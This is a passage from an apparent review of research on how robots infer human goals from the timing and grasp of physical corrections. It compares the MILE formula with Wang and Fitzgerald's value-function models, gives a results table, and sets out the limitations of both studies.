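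Because the exponents add up to one, the two sources together count as a single piece of evidence. If timing favoured one goal over another by 4 to 1 and the grasp favoured it by 10 to 1, the combined odds would be 4.8 to 1, not 40 to 1. The researchers chose an exponent of 0.8 for timing because it gave the best results on the measure they also used to compare the models, so the comparison may slightly overstate how well the combination performs.

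For corrections in the first 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the motion, timing and the grasp together identified the goal better than either did alone. When the latest corrections were included, the combination did worse than the grasp alone. By then the gripper was usually close to the right hole, so the grasp was already enough to identify the goal. Timing also added nothing when the robot had data on where the person let go, because people mostly let go very near the goal.

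So timing helps the robot interpret a correction before the person has finished it. A moving arm could use this to start assisting at the first touch. But in this task only 6.5 per cent of the corrections came in the first 70 per cent of the motion, so the arm could rarely have done this until late in the motion.

The formula also assumes that, for a given goal and plan, the moment of a correction is independent of how it starts. The researchers found that timing was nearly uncorrelated with where people grasped the gripper horizontally, but had a correlation of −0.60 with the height of the grasp. They accept this because the possible goals differ only in horizontal position. The assumption would be harder to defend in a task like carrying coffee, where people also care about height.

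### Comparing moments before the push

Wang and Fitzgerald use the time before a correction differently. They assume that the person prefers the corrected path to the planned continuation, and also liked some earlier moments better than later ones. In one version, the value of the robot's behaviour declines steadily until the person steps in. In another, it rises to a peak and then drops. Both versions compare neighbouring moments before the correction. A value function V scores each moment, and the probability that moment a is better than moment b is F((V(a) − V(b))/σ), where F is the same function as in MILE.

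They tested the resulting value functions on inferring the goal and on forecasting how many seconds remained before the person would step in. They scored goal inference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero when the inferred distribution equals the target. The table gives averages from the stage at which the researchers chose between model designs. The forecasting errors are for the best of the three weightings they tried.

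| Comparisons used | Goal mismatch, linear value | Goal mismatch, neural network | Forecasting error, neural network (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stepping in, point by point | 1.574 | 0.073 | 1.18 |
| After stepping in, whole paths | 1.704 | 0.703 | 1.12 |
| Before stepping in, steady decline | 2.095 | 0.159 | 0.94 |
| Before stepping in, peak then drop | 2.570 | 0.239 | 1.11 |

Comparisons from after the intervention were best for inferring the goal, and comparisons from before it were best for forecasting. In the final tests, a model with a separate value function for each source had the lowest goal mismatch, but the difference from the best single-source models was not significant. It forecast about as well as the steady-decline model, and did significantly better on both tasks than a version of MILE that the researchers had adapted to learn values.

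The linear value functions did far worse than the neural networks. This is a reason for caution about simple update rules for θ, which rely on a linear reward, although the features here described the motion rather than things like distance to a laptop.

People's opinion of the robot may not decline steadily, even though the mismatch for steady decline is low. The researchers trained each value function to make the comparisons point to the known correct goal. A flexible network can learn values that do this even if nobody experienced the motion that way.

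A shuffling test provides better evidence that history matters. Wang and Fitzgerald gave the forecasting network the same values in random order, and the errors grew significantly for five of the six models. The exception was the model trained on point-by-point comparisons from after the intervention. The order of the values therefore carries information about when a person will step in. Some of that information may only reflect how far the robot has got, since people tended to intervene late and the features included the distance to the goal.

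The two approaches to waiting also differ in how they weight a long wait. Under the MILE formula, every further moment of inaction adds evidence. Wang and Fitzgerald instead average the hundred or so neighbouring pairs in a ten-second wait, so that together they count as one comparison, as do the thirty pairs from a corrected path. Their two-source model then gives equal weight to the time before the intervention and the correction. As a result, a long wait counts no more than a short one. The right weight is probably somewhere in between, and depends on how closely the person was watching.

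### One correction at a time

The earlier of the two 2026 studies analysed only the first correction in each attempt, so it can show how a correction depends on the robot's earlier motion but not on earlier corrections. Wang and Fitzgerald's 876 corrections come from the same data, and their model likewise gives each attempt a single moment of intervention. They left out corrections in the last 10 per cent of the planned motion so that there would be enough motion before and after each correction to compare. They also tested forecasting only on attempts that people corrected, so their model predicts when a correction will come if there is one, but not whether an attempt will be corrected.

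Neither study tested online learning. Both fitted their models to recordings, and no robot used the results to change its behaviour. A robot that learned online would become more competent, and people might then step in sooner. A timing model trained on a robot that never improved could wrongly infer a worse fault or a stronger preference from those earlier pushes.

The recordings might also help with linked corrections. Participants could correct the robot again after it had replanned, but the researchers set those later corrections aside. In the grocery task, someone who means to move both arms would probably push the second soon after the first, while someone who notices the squeezed bag only later would take longer. If so, the time between two pushes could help a robot distinguish a planned second push from an afterthought. Nobody seems to have tested this.
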